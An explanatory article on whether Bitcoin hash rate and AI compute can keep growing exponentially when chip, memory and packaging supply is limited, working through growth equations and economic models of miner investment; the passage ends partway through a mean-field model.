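# Whether Bitcoin hash rate and AI compute can keep growing exponentially when hardware supply is the limit

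## What hash rate and AI compute are, and the hardware they depend on

In Bitcoin mining, computers race to add the next batch of payments, called a block, to Bitcoin's public ledger, and the winner collects newly created bitcoins. AI compute is the calculating power of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. Both depend on specialized chips from a handful of factories, and the capacity of both has grown exponentially for years, multiplying from one year to the next instead of rising by a steady amount. Exponential growth requires adding more capacity each year than the year before.

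### What a mining machine computes

A mining machine works by guessing. It runs a short summary of the candidate block, which includes a counter, through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a 256-bit number. Changing one digit of the input changes the output beyond recognition, so nobody can work backward from the output they want. Bitcoin's rules accept the block only if the output falls below a target. If it doesn't, the machine advances the counter and tries again, and each try is called a hash. The guesses have no use outside Bitcoin, but they make its ledger hard to forge, because anyone who wanted to rewrite an old block would have to redo the guessing for that block and every block after it.

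Hash rate is the number of guesses, or hashes, that all Bitcoin miners together make per second. A terahash (TH) is a trillion hashes, and the petahash (PH), exahash (EH) and zettahash (ZH) are each a thousand times larger than the last. In late November 2026 the network ran at a little over 1 ZH/s, or a thousand billion billion guesses per second.

Left alone, more guesses would mean faster blocks. Bitcoin prevents this with a number called the difficulty, which expresses how small the target is. At difficulty *D*, a valid block takes on average *D* × 2³² guesses (2³² is about 4.3 billion). Blocks should arrive every 600 seconds, so the hash rate *H* that matches a given difficulty is

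*H* = *D* × 2³² / 600.

After every 2,016 blocks, which should take 14 days, each computer in the network calculates a new difficulty by multiplying the old one by 14 days and dividing by the time the blocks actually took. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) reports that the 2,016 blocks ending on November 27, 2026 took 13.0 days, so the difficulty rose 7.61%, from 134.82 trillion to 145.09 trillion. The formula gives a hash rate of 1,038.6 EH/s for the new difficulty.

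Analysts also infer hash rate from how quickly blocks appear, because no meter counts the guesses. Block times vary by chance, and the Bitcoin engineer Lopp warns in *What is the Bitcoin Network's Real Hashrate?* that a short window can make the rate look far too high or too low, while a long one blurs real changes. Block arrivals follow a Poisson process, so an estimate from *n* blocks has a typical error of about 1/√*n*, or about 8% for one day's 144 blocks and 2% for a full period of 2,016. A record day is therefore mostly noise, but a 7.61% reset probably reflects a real change in hash rate because it is based on a full period.

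Even a good estimate covers only the machines that are switched on. The reset before that one, on November 14, cut difficulty by 9.13%, and Hashrate Index, a mining data service, traced it to expensive evening electricity in West Texas. Owners there turned machines off and then back on when power got cheaper, without adding or removing any hardware.

### Why more machines do not raise the reward

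The winner of each block receives a subsidy of 3.125 new bitcoins plus the fees that users attach to their payments. The fees are currently small, adding 0.61% to the subsidy over the two weeks to November 27. At the intended pace of 144 blocks a day, the subsidy across the network totals 450 bitcoins a day.

The November reset shows that when machines join, those 450 bitcoins a day are split more ways. According to BTC Mining Markets, one petahash per second (PH/s) could expect 0.00046627 bitcoins a day before the reset and 0.00043328 after it, a drop of 7.08%. The total hash rate was 965,100 PH/s before and 1,038,600 PH/s after, so the expected total was 450 bitcoins a day both times. Between resets the total can vary slightly because fast blocks pay out early, but the next adjustment removes the gain. The only scheduled change is that the subsidy halves every 210,000 blocks, or roughly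 four years, and the next halving should come around April 2028.

Hashprice is what a miner earns per day for one unit of hash rate. The mining-services company Luxor coined the term in 2019, and Luxor's *Hashprice* lists the inputs as the subsidy, the fees, the difficulty and, for a figure in dollars, the price of bitcoin. Belov (2026) reported in *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* that hashprice stood at $19.04 per PH/s per day on December 6, 2026. A week earlier it had settled at $25.93, then a record low. The difficulty did not change between those dates and fees contribute little, so nearly all of the fall must have come from the price of bitcoin.

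Hashprice is revenue, and a miner's largest cost is electricity. Miners rate a machine's efficiency in joules per terahash (J/TH), the energy it uses to make a trillion guesses, so lower is better. A watt is one joule per second, so this equals the machine's watts divided by its terahashes per second. Belov compares two models from the manufacturer Bitmain. The newer S21 XP draws 3,645 watts for 270 TH/s, or 13.5 J/TH, and the older S19K Pro draws 2,760 watts for 120 TH/s, or 23 J/TH. One PH/s of either model earns $19.04 a day. The newer machines use 324 kilowatt-hours a day to provide it, which costs $16.20 at five cents per kilowatt-hour. At the same rate, electricity for the older ones costs $27.60, more than they earn.

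Hashprice and energy use per terahash (J/TH) together determine which machines are worth running. The break-even electricity price, in dollars per kilowatt-hour, is the hashprice divided by 24 times the J/TH figure. In early December 2026 it was about 5.9 cents for the S21 XP and 3.5 cents for the S19K Pro, excluding the cost of repairs, cooling and the machine itself.

### AI accelerators and the H100-equivalent

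An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic that AI models need, mostly huge numbers of multiplications and additions that can run in parallel. Nvidia's GPUs, which descend from graphics chips, are the best known. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon has a series called Trainium. Accelerators differ so much in computing power that counting them is a poor measure of total capacity.

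To compare different AI chips, each is usually converted into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, divides the largest number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the same figure for the H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

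"8-bit" means that the chip uses eight binary digits for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, and as a rough rule, halving the length doubles the speed. Chips with the same speed at 8 bits may differ at 4 or 16. Epoch AI considers this a minor problem in most cases, because speed tends to change with number length in the same way across chips.

A bigger gap in the H100-equivalent is that it leaves out memory and networking. A chip can only process data that has reached it, and when a large model answers a user, the chip may spend much of its time waiting for data from its own memory or from neighboring chips. Nvidia's H20, a slowed-down model for the Chinese market, counts as only 0.15 of an H100 in Epoch AI's tables, although its memory delivers data faster than the H100's does. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that takes memory and communication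 between chips into account. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. The H100-equivalent may therefore have considerably understated recent growth in how much AI work the world's chips can do.

The chip counts are also estimates. Chip companies do not publish consistent sales figures, so Epoch AI works from revenue, prices and press reports, and the top of most of its 90% ranges is about twice the bottom. It also counts chips when they are delivered, whether or not they have been plugged in. Hash rate has the opposite bias because it leaves out idle machines, which make no guesses.

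### From design to electricity

The main designers of mining machines are Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan, which together hold over 99% of the market (Bitmain alone has 82%), according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). The main designers of accelerators are Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which relies on a separate Chinese supply chain. Designers send their plans to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all leading accelerators. Bitmain has also long relied on TSMC, and MicroBT on Samsung. Foundries need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools for the finest patterns, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds them. Mining chips need little further work after the foundry. The manufacturer mounts many of them on circuit boards and adds fans and a power supply. An accelerator still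 needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of memory chips from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and processor into one unit. TSMC calls its version of this packaging CoWoS. Assemblers such as Foxconn and Quanta then build the packaged accelerators into servers. Finally, both kinds of machine need a site with electricity. Mining companies such as MARA and Riot run their own sites, while five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

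Both supply chains therefore depend on foundries, and through them on ASML, but only AI accelerators also need HBM and advanced packaging. A mining chip needs neither because its input is only 80 bytes long and each guess is independent, so it has almost nothing to store or pass to other chips. A shortage of HBM can hold up accelerators for a year without delaying mining machines, while a shortage of foundry capacity can delay both.

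Bitcoin mining and AI compute also both need large grid connections, which are scarce, and their power demands are similar in size. The Cambridge report put Bitcoin mining's electricity use at 138 terawatt-hours a year as of mid-2024, an average draw of about 16 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the accelerators sold by January 2026 would draw more than 10 gigawatts at full load, and the servers and buildings around them roughly double that.

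Total output depends on whichever input runs out first, which economists call the binding constraint. Suppose a year's supply of wafers (the silicon discs from which foundries cut chips) is enough for ten million accelerators, packaging capacity for seven million and memory for six million. The industry can then make only six million. More wafers would not raise output, and more memory would raise it only to seven million, where packaging would become the binding constraint. Something similar seems to have happened in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that the four largest accelerator designers outside China used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging capacity that year but only about 12% of its advanced processor chips, and inferred that memory and packaging were the main limits.

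### How fast both have grown

The stock of hash rate or AI compute is all the capacity that exists at a given moment, and the flow is the capacity buyers add over a period. The stock at the end of a year equals the stock at the start, plus the year's flow, minus whatever owners retire. Retirement matters in mining, where the firms in the Cambridge survey expected to phase out 11.1% of their hash rate by the end of 2024. Epoch AI leaves retirement out of its AI figures because it considers most of the stock too new for retirement to matter much.

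Bitcoin's difficulty was 1 when the network started in January 2009. By the formula above, that corresponds to about 7 million guesses a second, which a few ordinary computers could manage. In late November 2026 the difficulty was 145 trillion, so the hash rate was about 145 trillion times its starting level. It had doubled 47 times in just under 18 years, or once every four and a half months on average. Growth is now slower than that average. Most of the doublings came in the first six years, as miners moved from ordinary processors to graphics cards and then to ASICs, chips that do nothing but Bitcoin hashing. The record difficulty, 155.97 trillion, dates from October 29, 2025, and EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026) describes the time since then as the longest the network has ever gone without a new high.

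The record for AI compute is shorter than for hash rate, and its growth has been faster. According to Epoch AI, the total stock of AI compute has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling roughly every seven months. By January 2026 it had passed 15 million H100-equivalents. The amount of new compute being added has grown more slowly, at about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

### A fixed reward and an open market

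The economic difference between hash rate and AI compute matters more than the technical ones. Bitcoin miners share a fixed reward however much hash rate they add, while AI companies can earn more revenue by adding compute.

If a miner with 1% of the network doubles its number of machines, its share rises to 2 parts in 101, or 1.98%, and its income almost doubles. All of that gain comes from other miners' income. If every miner doubles, the shares return to where they began and miners still earn 450 bitcoins a day in total, but their electricity bill doubles, or rises somewhat less if the new machines are more efficient. Each miner therefore has a reason to buy more machines, even though the purchases don't raise the group's income. A higher bitcoin price can raise it, but adding machines doesn't raise the price.

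No rule of this kind caps what customers may pay for AI. If a company has more requests than its chips can serve, another thousand accelerators let it sell more without taking revenue from a competitor. That is one reason buyers have kept spending more. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

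If AI compute grows faster than demand for it, the rent on each chip will fall, much as hashprice does. Some owners already insure against this. Hashrate Index describes a deal in which the cloud company Hyperbolic bought a guaranteed minimum price for a year of rental income from Nvidia's B200 chips. But a fall in rents would depend on demand, and cheaper compute might attract new customers, whereas in mining, added hash rate automatically reduces the bitcoin that each unit of hash rate earns within about two weeks.

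Mining companies are well placed to compare the two businesses because many own sites that could house either kind of machine. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Mining Q3 Look-Back and 2026 Outlook* (2025) calculated that in November 2025 a new mining machine needed more than 1,200 days to pay for itself, a period extending well past the next halving. Miners were borrowing heavily at the time, much of it for AI data centers.

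## How a supply limit changes the shape of growth

The effect of a hardware shortage on growth follows from one equation. Let *C*(*t*) be the stock of computing capacity at the start of year *t*. During the year factories make *u*(*t*) machines, each with computing power *e*(*t*), and owners retire a share *d* of the old stock. The next year then starts with

*C*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *d*) · *C*(*t*) + *e*(*t*) · *u*(*t*).

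The variable *e* is the capacity of one machine, measured in hash rate for Bitcoin mining and in H100 equivalents for AI. The equation only tallies capacity, and it assumes that every machine is running by the end of the year it was made. The shape of the growth depends mainly on the capacity added each year, *e*·*u*, and on whether buyers or factories determine that amount.

Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents after a year of 3.3-fold growth. The year began with about 6.1 million, so buyers added about 13.9 million. The real figures for 2025 were similar. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put total sales by the end of that year at roughly 20 million, with about 16 million in operation, assuming chips take three months to go into service. Epoch AI also estimated that the stock had tripled during the year.

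### Additions that grow with the stock

Growth is exponential when each year's additions are a constant fraction *g* of the stock. Replacing *e*·*u* with *g*·*C*(*t*) gives *C*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *d* + *g*)·*C*(*t*), so the stock is multiplied by the same factor every year.

Reinvestment can produce this pattern. Suppose a unit of capacity earns *r* dollars a year after running costs, owners spend a share *s* of that on new machines, and new capacity costs *p* dollars per unit. They add *s*·*r*·*C*/*p* units a year, so *g* = *s*·*r*/*p*. If a $10,000 machine earns $5,000 a year after running costs, an owner who reinvests all of it can expand by half every year, as long as more machines are available at that price. For capacity to grow 3.3-fold a year by reinvestment alone, the same machine would have to earn $23,000 a year. Growth that fast almost certainly needs outside money, from loans, investors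 or a company's other businesses. It can still be exponential if the outside money grows in proportion to existing capacity.

One small miner can compound its earnings this way, but miners as a whole share a fixed number of bitcoins, so *r* falls as *C* rises and the total, *r*·*C*, doesn't grow. If the prices of bitcoin and hash rate stay constant, miners who reinvest everything can add at most the same amount of hash rate each year, so it grows at most linearly, even with unlimited machines for sale. Reinvestment can make hash rate grow exponentially only if bitcoin keeps getting more expensive or hash rate keeps getting cheaper.

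### Additions that factories fix

Growth is supply-limited when buyers would take more machines at a price that covers the cost of making them, and demand-limited when they would not. If buyers want to add *g*·*C* to a stock of *C* and factories can make *e*·*u*, actual additions are the smaller of the two. The stock grows exponentially until it reaches *e*·*u*/*g*, and after that it grows only by what factories can make.

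Suppose factories then make the same number of machines every year, with the same power. With no retirement, the stock after *t* years is

*C*(*t*) = *C*(0) + *e*·*u*·*t*,

which is a straight line. Additions do not fall when the limit takes hold. They just stop rising, so a chart of the stock has no visible break at that point. In the example, buyers who wanted another year of 3.3-fold growth would ask for 46 million H100-equivalents and get 13.9 million.

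The percentage growth rate drops quickly because the same amount is added each year to a larger stock. The rate is 1/(*t* + *C*(0)/(*e*·*u*)), where *C*(0)/(*e*·*u*) is the starting stock measured in years of production, here 1.4. Growth is 70% in the first year, 41% in the second, 29% in the third and below 10% in the tenth. After enough years, the starting stock hardly matters and the rate is roughly 1/*t*. Doubling from 20 to 40 million takes 1.4 years, and doubling again takes 2.9.

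Retirement eventually stops even linear growth. If owners retire a constant share *d* each year, the stock rises until *d*·*C* equals *e*·*u*, which happens at

*C* = *e*·*u*/*d*.

From then on, every new machine replaces an old one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the typical life of an Nvidia chip at about three to six years, or a *d* of about 33% to 17%. With 13.9 million H100-equivalents arriving each year, the stock would level off between 42 and 84 million.

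A constant *d* is a crude assumption for a stock this young. After a year of 3.3-fold growth, 70% of the capacity is less than a year old, and very little is due for replacement. But that 70% will wear out at about the same time. If every chip lasted exactly four years, the stock in the example would grow almost as fast as the straight line for two years, reach 56 million in the third and then stay there. In mining, *d* also changes with the price of bitcoin, because owners switch off machines that earn less than their electricity costs.

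### The same number of better machines

Factories can make the same number of machines each year while each machine gets more powerful. If *e* rises by a fixed percentage *q* a year and *u* stays constant, additions also rise by *q* a year. Without retirement, if *A* is the addition in the year just ended, the stock after *t* more years is

*C*(*t*) = *C*(0) + *A* · (1 + *q*) · [(1 + *q*)^*t* − 1] / *q*.

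The term (1 + *q*)^*t* eventually outgrows everything else, so the stock ends up growing exponentially at *q* a year, the slower rate of chip improvement. Retiring hardware makes the stock smaller but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. If *q* is 35%, the stock approaches about 3.9 times the latest year's additions when nobody retires anything, and 2.25 times when owners retire a quarter of it each year.

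The 35% comes from Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, an appendix to the AI 2027 scenario. Dean assumed that computing power per unit of chip area would keep growing at its long-run rate of 1.35-fold a year. The stock's growth would take years to slow to that rate. Starting from 3.3-fold a year, it would fall to 1.94-fold, then 1.65, then 1.53, and would still be 1.41 in the sixth year.

People in the mining business sometimes use "exponential" to mean "very fast", which leaves out slower exponential growth. *Bitcoin Hashrate Expected to Follow Moore's Law by Top Industry Analyst* reports that Bob Burnett, who runs the mining company Barefoot Mining, does not expect exponential growth in hash rate and thinks it will more likely follow Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That doubling is exponential growth of about 41% a year.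 If hash rate per machine kept up with it, a flat supply of machines would be enough to sustain that growth in total hash rate.

Real machines improve in jumps. With *u* constant, a new generation makes the line steeper, and the line then stays straight until the next generation arrives. Bitcoin may have gone through one such jump in 2019. *A System Dynamics Model of Bitcoin* (Lasi and Saul, 2020) treats hash rate as a stock whose inflow depends on mining profitability. To fit the historical data, Lasi and Saul had to make the inflow respond 5.6 times faster from mid-2019. New machines with about five times the hash rate of the older ones had just gone on sale, so Lasi and Saul suggested that manufacturers were shipping roughly as many machines as before. However, they did not count machines, and they admitted that changing the response time partway through was a "quick and dirty" trick,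 so the similarity of the two numbers is suggestive at best.

### Factories that keep growing

A fixed output of machines is a severe assumption, because chipmakers respond to a shortage by expanding. How fast they can expand depends on their own suppliers. Suppose a toolmaker delivers *k* chip-making tools every year, and each tool lets factories make *m* more machines a year. (ASML's output of EUV tools is the obvious candidate for such a ceiling.) If the tools don't wear out, machine output rises in a straight line:

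*u*(*t*) = *u*(0) + *m*·*k*·*t*.

Adding up the yearly output gives the stock:

*C*(*t*) = *C*(0) + *e* · [*u*(0)·*t* + *m*·*k*·*t*(*t* − 1)/2].

The *t*² in the last term makes this quadratic growth, so each year's addition is larger than the last by the same amount. The percentage growth rate still falls toward zero, eventually as 2/*t* instead of 1/*t*. The same reasoning applies one step further up the supply chain. If the toolmaker's own output rose in a straight line, the compute stock would grow as *t*³ and its growth rate would eventually fall as 3/*t*. A bottleneck far up the chain therefore slows compute growth later and more gently than one in the last factory. If *e* also rises 35% a year, the growth rate in each case falls toward 35% instead of zero.

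Factories may also expand by a percentage each year. Dean assumed that from 2025 to 2027, machine output would grow 1.65-fold a year and power per machine 1.35-fold, so additions would grow by 1.65 × 1.35, or about 2.2-fold a year. After that, Dean expected a wafer shortage to cut growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year. Additions would then grow by 1.25 × 1.35, or about 1.7-fold a year, so the supply limit would slow exponential growth without ending it.

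When several inputs grow at different speeds, the slowest-growing one need not be the one that limits growth, because there may be spare supply of it. Spare supply is one thing left out of a teaching calculator from Stanford, which its description calls a "pedagogical toy". Its default settings have chip production growing 45% a year, networking 35%, memory bandwidth 28% and energy 15%, so usable compute grows 15%. But suppose data centers had enough power for three times as many chips as exist, the power supply grew 15% a year, and the chips' demand for power grew 65%. Electricity would not limit growth for another three years, and until then compute would grow as fast as the chips did.

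### Three more years from 20 million

The table extends the example under four assumptions, with no hardware retired in any of them. In the third row, factories add the same amount of production capacity each year, set at a fifth of the original output for illustration.

| Assumption about additions | After 1 year (millions) | After 2 years | After 3 years | Growth in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
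| They keep pace with a stock growing 3.3-fold a year | 66 | 218 | 719 | 230% |
| They stay at 13.9 million a year | 34 | 48 | 62 | 29% |
| They rise by 2.8 million a year | 37 | 56 | 79 | 40% |
| The same number of machines, each 35% more powerful every year | 39 | 64 | 99 | 53% |

Sustaining 3.3-fold growth a year would take about 501 million H100-equivalents of new capacity in the third year alone, 36 times what buyers added in the starting year. All three supply-limited cases end with at most one-seventh of the stock on that path. They are closer to one another, especially early on. Frozen additions and additions that rise 35% a year lead to stocks only 14% apart after one year and 59% apart by the third. The gap keeps widening because the stock's growth rate approaches zero when additions are frozen and 35% when they rise.

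### Telling the shapes apart in data

In principle, the yearly changes in stock are enough to distinguish linear, quadratic and exponential growth. If growth is linear, the stock rises by the same amount each year. If it is quadratic, the yearly increase itself rises by a constant amount. If it is exponential, the stock is multiplied by the same factor each year. On an ordinary chart, linear growth is a straight line and exponential growth curves upward. On a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by a fixed factor, exponential growth is a straight line and linear growth flattens out.

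But just after growth has changed speed, the test should use yearly additions rather than the stock. In the table's last row, additions rise by exactly 35% every year, yet the stock's yearly multiple keeps falling, so its curve on a logarithmic chart flattens much as it does under linear growth. If the additions are charted on a logarithmic scale instead, constant additions form a flat line and additions growing 35% a year form a straight line sloping up.

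The stock's growth rate can fall for years even when no new constraint is holding back supply. If the stock multiplied by *R* last year and additions grow by a factor of *G* this year, the stock will multiply by 1 + *G*·(1 − 1/*R*) this year. Additions of AI compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If *R* starts at 3.3 and *G* stays at 2.5, the stock multiplies by 2.7 the next year, then 2.6, then 2.5. Someone watching only the stock could mistake this slowdown for a tightening shortage, even though additions are still growing 2.5-fold a year.

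Fitting an exponential curve to sales also doesn't show that growth is exponential. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gets its 3.3-fold annual rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. This method assumes exponential growth, and the range covers only uncertainty about the rate. Sales that were gradually slowing to linear growth would also produce a rate and a range. Even if growth is exponential, the range leads to very different projections. After three years, 20 million would become about 390 million at 2.7-fold a year and almost 1.4 billion at 4.1-fold.

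Slow exponential growth is much harder to distinguish from linear growth than fast exponential growth is. Suppose a stock grows from 20 to 55 million in three years. At a steady 40% a year, it reaches 28 million after one year and 39 million after two. Along a straight line, it reaches 32 and 43 million. The two paths are never more than about 13% apart, and Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales are not that precise, although an error that repeats every quarter, such as a price that is always 10% too high, would not change the shape. Growth of 3.3-fold a year is easy to distinguish from linear growth. It would take the stock from 20 to 719 million in three years, reaching 66 million after the first, while a straight line would reach 253 million, nearly four times as much. The evidence is therefore weakest after growth has slowed, which is when it is most needed.

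Between chip generations, *e* barely moves, so if the number of new chips each quarter is steady, growth looks linear for several quarters. Sales of AI compute show some signs of slowing further since 2024, but Bogaart and colleagues report that the change is not statistically significant and may be a lull between generations. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not booked any revenue from its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter. A fair test has to measure growth from one stage of a generation to the same stage of the next, which takes about two years at Nvidia's recent pace.

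Analysts can estimate only the total hash rate from block times, so they have to calculate additions by subtracting one estimate from the next. Each two-week estimate is uncertain by about 2%, so the difference between two of them is uncertain by about 3%. A network growing 30% a year grows only 1% in two weeks, so the error is about three times the size of the addition, and owners switching machines off and on adds more noise. Over a full year, the same 3% error is small compared with 30% growth, but measuring this way gives only one useful data point a year.

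### What linear growth requires

Exponential growth becomes linear only if the number of machines made each year and the power of each machine both stop rising, or if, by coincidence, one falls as fast as the other rises. Nvidia's recent sales show that a flat count of machines is not enough. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 1.07 million AI accelerators in the third quarter of 2024 and 1.03 million in the third quarter of 2025, but their total computing power almost tripled, from 0.83 million to 2.37 million H100-equivalents. Across all the designers in Epoch's database, the number of chips rose by 20% and their total power by a factor of 2.9.

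The Nvidia count may be a little low for 2025. Epoch AI's total for Blackwell, the generation after the H100, was about 15% below the 3 million that Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped by October of that year. Correcting for that would turn the small fall in units into a small rise, but most of the year's growth would still have come from more powerful chips.

Growth has at times been less lopsided. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, as the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, doubled its shipments of TPU compute in a single quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips shipped rose about 65%, which implies that compute per chip rose about 21%.

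Counting chips can mislead, though, because a more powerful chip may just be a bigger one. A Blackwell accelerator contains two large pieces of silicon, called dies, where an H100 contains one. Counted in dies, Nvidia's sales rose 80% between those two quarters, from about 1.07 million to 1.92 million, so factories had to supply much more silicon even though the number of chips looks flat. Power per die rose by about 58%, partly because Nvidia sold far fewer of the deliberately slowed H20s. Dean also corrected for chip size when projecting that a Rubin chip would have six times the power of an H100 on 2.4 times the area. Per unit of area, that is a 2.5-fold gain over three years, or the 35% a year in the example.

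If wafers are scarce, a chip with twice the compute on twice the silicon doesn't increase the world's total compute, because factories can make only half as many. A new design raises the total only if it gets more compute from each wafer, or from each memory stack or unit of packaging capacity if that is the scarcest input. Growth becomes linear only when the supply of the scarcest input stops rising and designers stop getting more compute from each unit of it.

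## How miners' investment responds when machines are scarce

The growth formulas take buyers' demand for machines as given. In mining, demand depends on the hash rate already running, because each added machine reduces the income of all the others. Miners may therefore stop buying long before factories reach their limit, and a slowdown caused by weak demand can look the same on a chart of hash rate as one caused by a machine shortage. Most economic models that predict how much hash rate miners will build leave out any limit on the supply of machines. They are useful as a baseline because a real shortage should produce a particular kind of error in their forecasts.

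### Free entry puts a ceiling on hashprice

In the simplest models, anyone can start mining, and miners keep joining until the last one to join only just covers its costs. In *A Game-Theoretic Foundation for Bitcoin's Price* (2025), for example, each potential miner has a fixed cost per unit of hash rate and mines whenever hashprice is at least that high. If bitcoin's price rises, hashprice rises and miners with higher costs join, which pushes hashprice back down until it equals the cost of the last miner to join. In this model, machines are always available immediately.

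Real miners also have to buy their machines, which are nearly worthless for anything except mining. *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining* (Prat and Walter, 2018) models that purchase. A miner buys a machine if its expected lifetime revenue, discounted to the present, covers its price and electricity. If hashprice were high enough to leave a profit beyond that, more miners would buy machines, and the added hash rate would push hashprice down until the profit was gone. This puts a ceiling on hashprice. Miners buy machines only when hashprice reaches the ceiling, and then just enough to keep it from rising further. When hashprice is lower, they keep running the machines they already own.

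The ceiling falls over time because hardware improves. If the cost of buying and running a unit of hash rate falls at a rate *a* per year, so does the ceiling. Let *M* be the dollars that the whole network pays miners in a year and *H* the hash rate, so that hashprice, as a yearly figure, is *M*/*H*. If the ceiling starts at *B*, the hash rate on day *t* is

*H*(*t*) = the larger of *H*(*t* − 1) and *M*(*t*) · e^(*at*) / *B*, with *a* scaled to days.

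The first quantity keeps hash rate from falling, since Prat and Walter assume for simplicity that miners never switch a machine off. The second is the hash rate at which hashprice equals the ceiling. While miners are buying, hash rate grows at a rate equal to *a* plus the growth rate of *M*. If *M* is flat, hash rate grows only as fast as hardware improves, however many machines the factories could make.

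A machine has to earn its cost back quickly, because better machines keep joining the network and reducing its share of the rewards. If *M* never changed, the ceiling would be the machine's total cost, including its price and all future electricity, multiplied by the sum of *a* and the interest rate. For 2014 to 2017, Prat and Walter put *a* at 0.76 and assumed an interest rate of 10%, so a machine with a total cost of $1,000 would have to start out earning $860 a year. With the actual trend and volatility of miners' rewards in those years, their formula gives about $1,060 a year. Volatility raises the ceiling because new miners arrive and take much of the gain when bitcoin's price jumps, but nothing offsets the loss when the price falls.

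They estimated that the total cost in October 2014 was $1,825 per TH/s, which implies a ceiling of about $5,300 a day per PH/s. Belov reported a hashprice of $19.04 for early December 2026.

This rule can produce a long plateau with no shortage of machines at all. Suppose hashprice is at the ceiling when the block subsidy halves, and the price of bitcoin stays put. Hashprice drops to half the ceiling, and miners buy nothing until hardware progress has cut the ceiling by half as well. With *a* at 0.76 that takes 11 months. At a slower 0.26, which is closer to how fast machine prices fell around 2020, it takes two years and eight months. (Real miners see halvings coming, so they would probably slow their purchases beforehand and the plateau would be less abrupt.)

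### How well the ceiling predicts hash rate

Prat and Walter tested the rule on data from April 2011 to January 2013, when miners mostly used graphics cards, and from October 2014 to March 2017, when they used ASICs. They left out the switch to ASICs because hardware improved much faster than usual during it, and the model requires a steady rate of progress.

The model had only two adjustable numbers for each period, *a* and *B*, which were fitted to 608 data points in the first period and 913 in the second. The simulation started from the real hash rate on the first day and after that used only the miners' dollar rewards as input. Errors could therefore have accumulated, but the simulated hash rate followed the real one closely over both periods. The fitted values of *a* imply that each year the cost of hash rate fell to less than a third of its previous level in the first period and to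 a little under half in the second. Both declines are much faster than Moore's law.

A better test is to fit the model on early data and predict the rest. This worked well for the ASIC years, even when Prat and Walter fitted the model to only a small part of the period. The test was much less conclusive for the graphics-card years. Hash rate rose only at the beginning and end of that period, so hashprice reached the ceiling too rarely to estimate the ceiling well.

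Some of the model's remaining errors cluster around the July 2016 halving, which miners in the model do not anticipate. Others follow days when bitcoin's price jumped by 30% or more. Hashprice then rose above the ceiling for a while, which Prat and Walter attribute to frictions such as delays in making and delivering machines. It always returned to the ceiling quickly because hash rate caught up, not because bitcoin's price fell. In the years they studied, the supply of machines seems to have delayed investment only briefly.

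The good fit does not show that machines were cheap or plentiful. Prat and Walter estimated the ceiling from hash rate and did not check it against what machines cost to make. If a shortage had let manufacturers charge double throughout the period, miners would have waited for a higher hashprice before buying, and the estimated ceiling would have been higher. Scarcity would have worsened the fit only if it had changed during the period.

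### When miners can add machines only gradually

*Mean Field Game Approach to Bitcoin Mining* (Bertucci, Bertucci and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption that miners can buy any number of machines at once and instead limits how fast they can expand. Miners may face this limit because manufacturers have sold out or because new warehouses take time and money, and the mathematics is the same in both cases.

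They count hash rate in current machines. Let *K* be the number of today's machines that it would take to reproduce the whole network. Hardware progress shrinks *K* at the rate *a* even when every old machine keeps running, because each new machine does the work of more old ones. Let *U* be the value of one machine, meaning its discounted future revenue minus its electricity. Miners buy more when machines are worth more, so purchases are λ*U* a year, where λ measures how easily they can get machines and put them to work. Then

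yearly change in *K* = λ*U* − *aK*.

Suppose the network's reward is constant and *K* starts small. Few machines share the reward, so each is worth a lot and miners buy many. As *K* grows, each machine's share shrinks, *U* falls and purchases slow. Meanwhile the loss to obsolescence, *aK*, grows. Eventually purchases only make up for obsolescence and *K* stops changing. Miners then buy the same number of machines every year, but each year's machines are better than the last year's, so hash rate grows at the rate of technological progress.

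Hash rate would follow the same path if factories made a fixed number of steadily improving machines. In this case, the number is fixed because miners don't want more machines.

Making machines harder to get, which means lowering λ, leaves fewer of them sharing the same reward. Each is then worth more, and the higher value draws in purchases in spite of the difficulty, until they again balance obsolescence. If electricity is cheap enough to ignore, the network's reward is one unit a year and *i* is the interest rate, the balance lies at

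*K* = √(λ / (*a*(*a* + *i*))) and *U* = √(*a* / (λ(*a* + *i*))).

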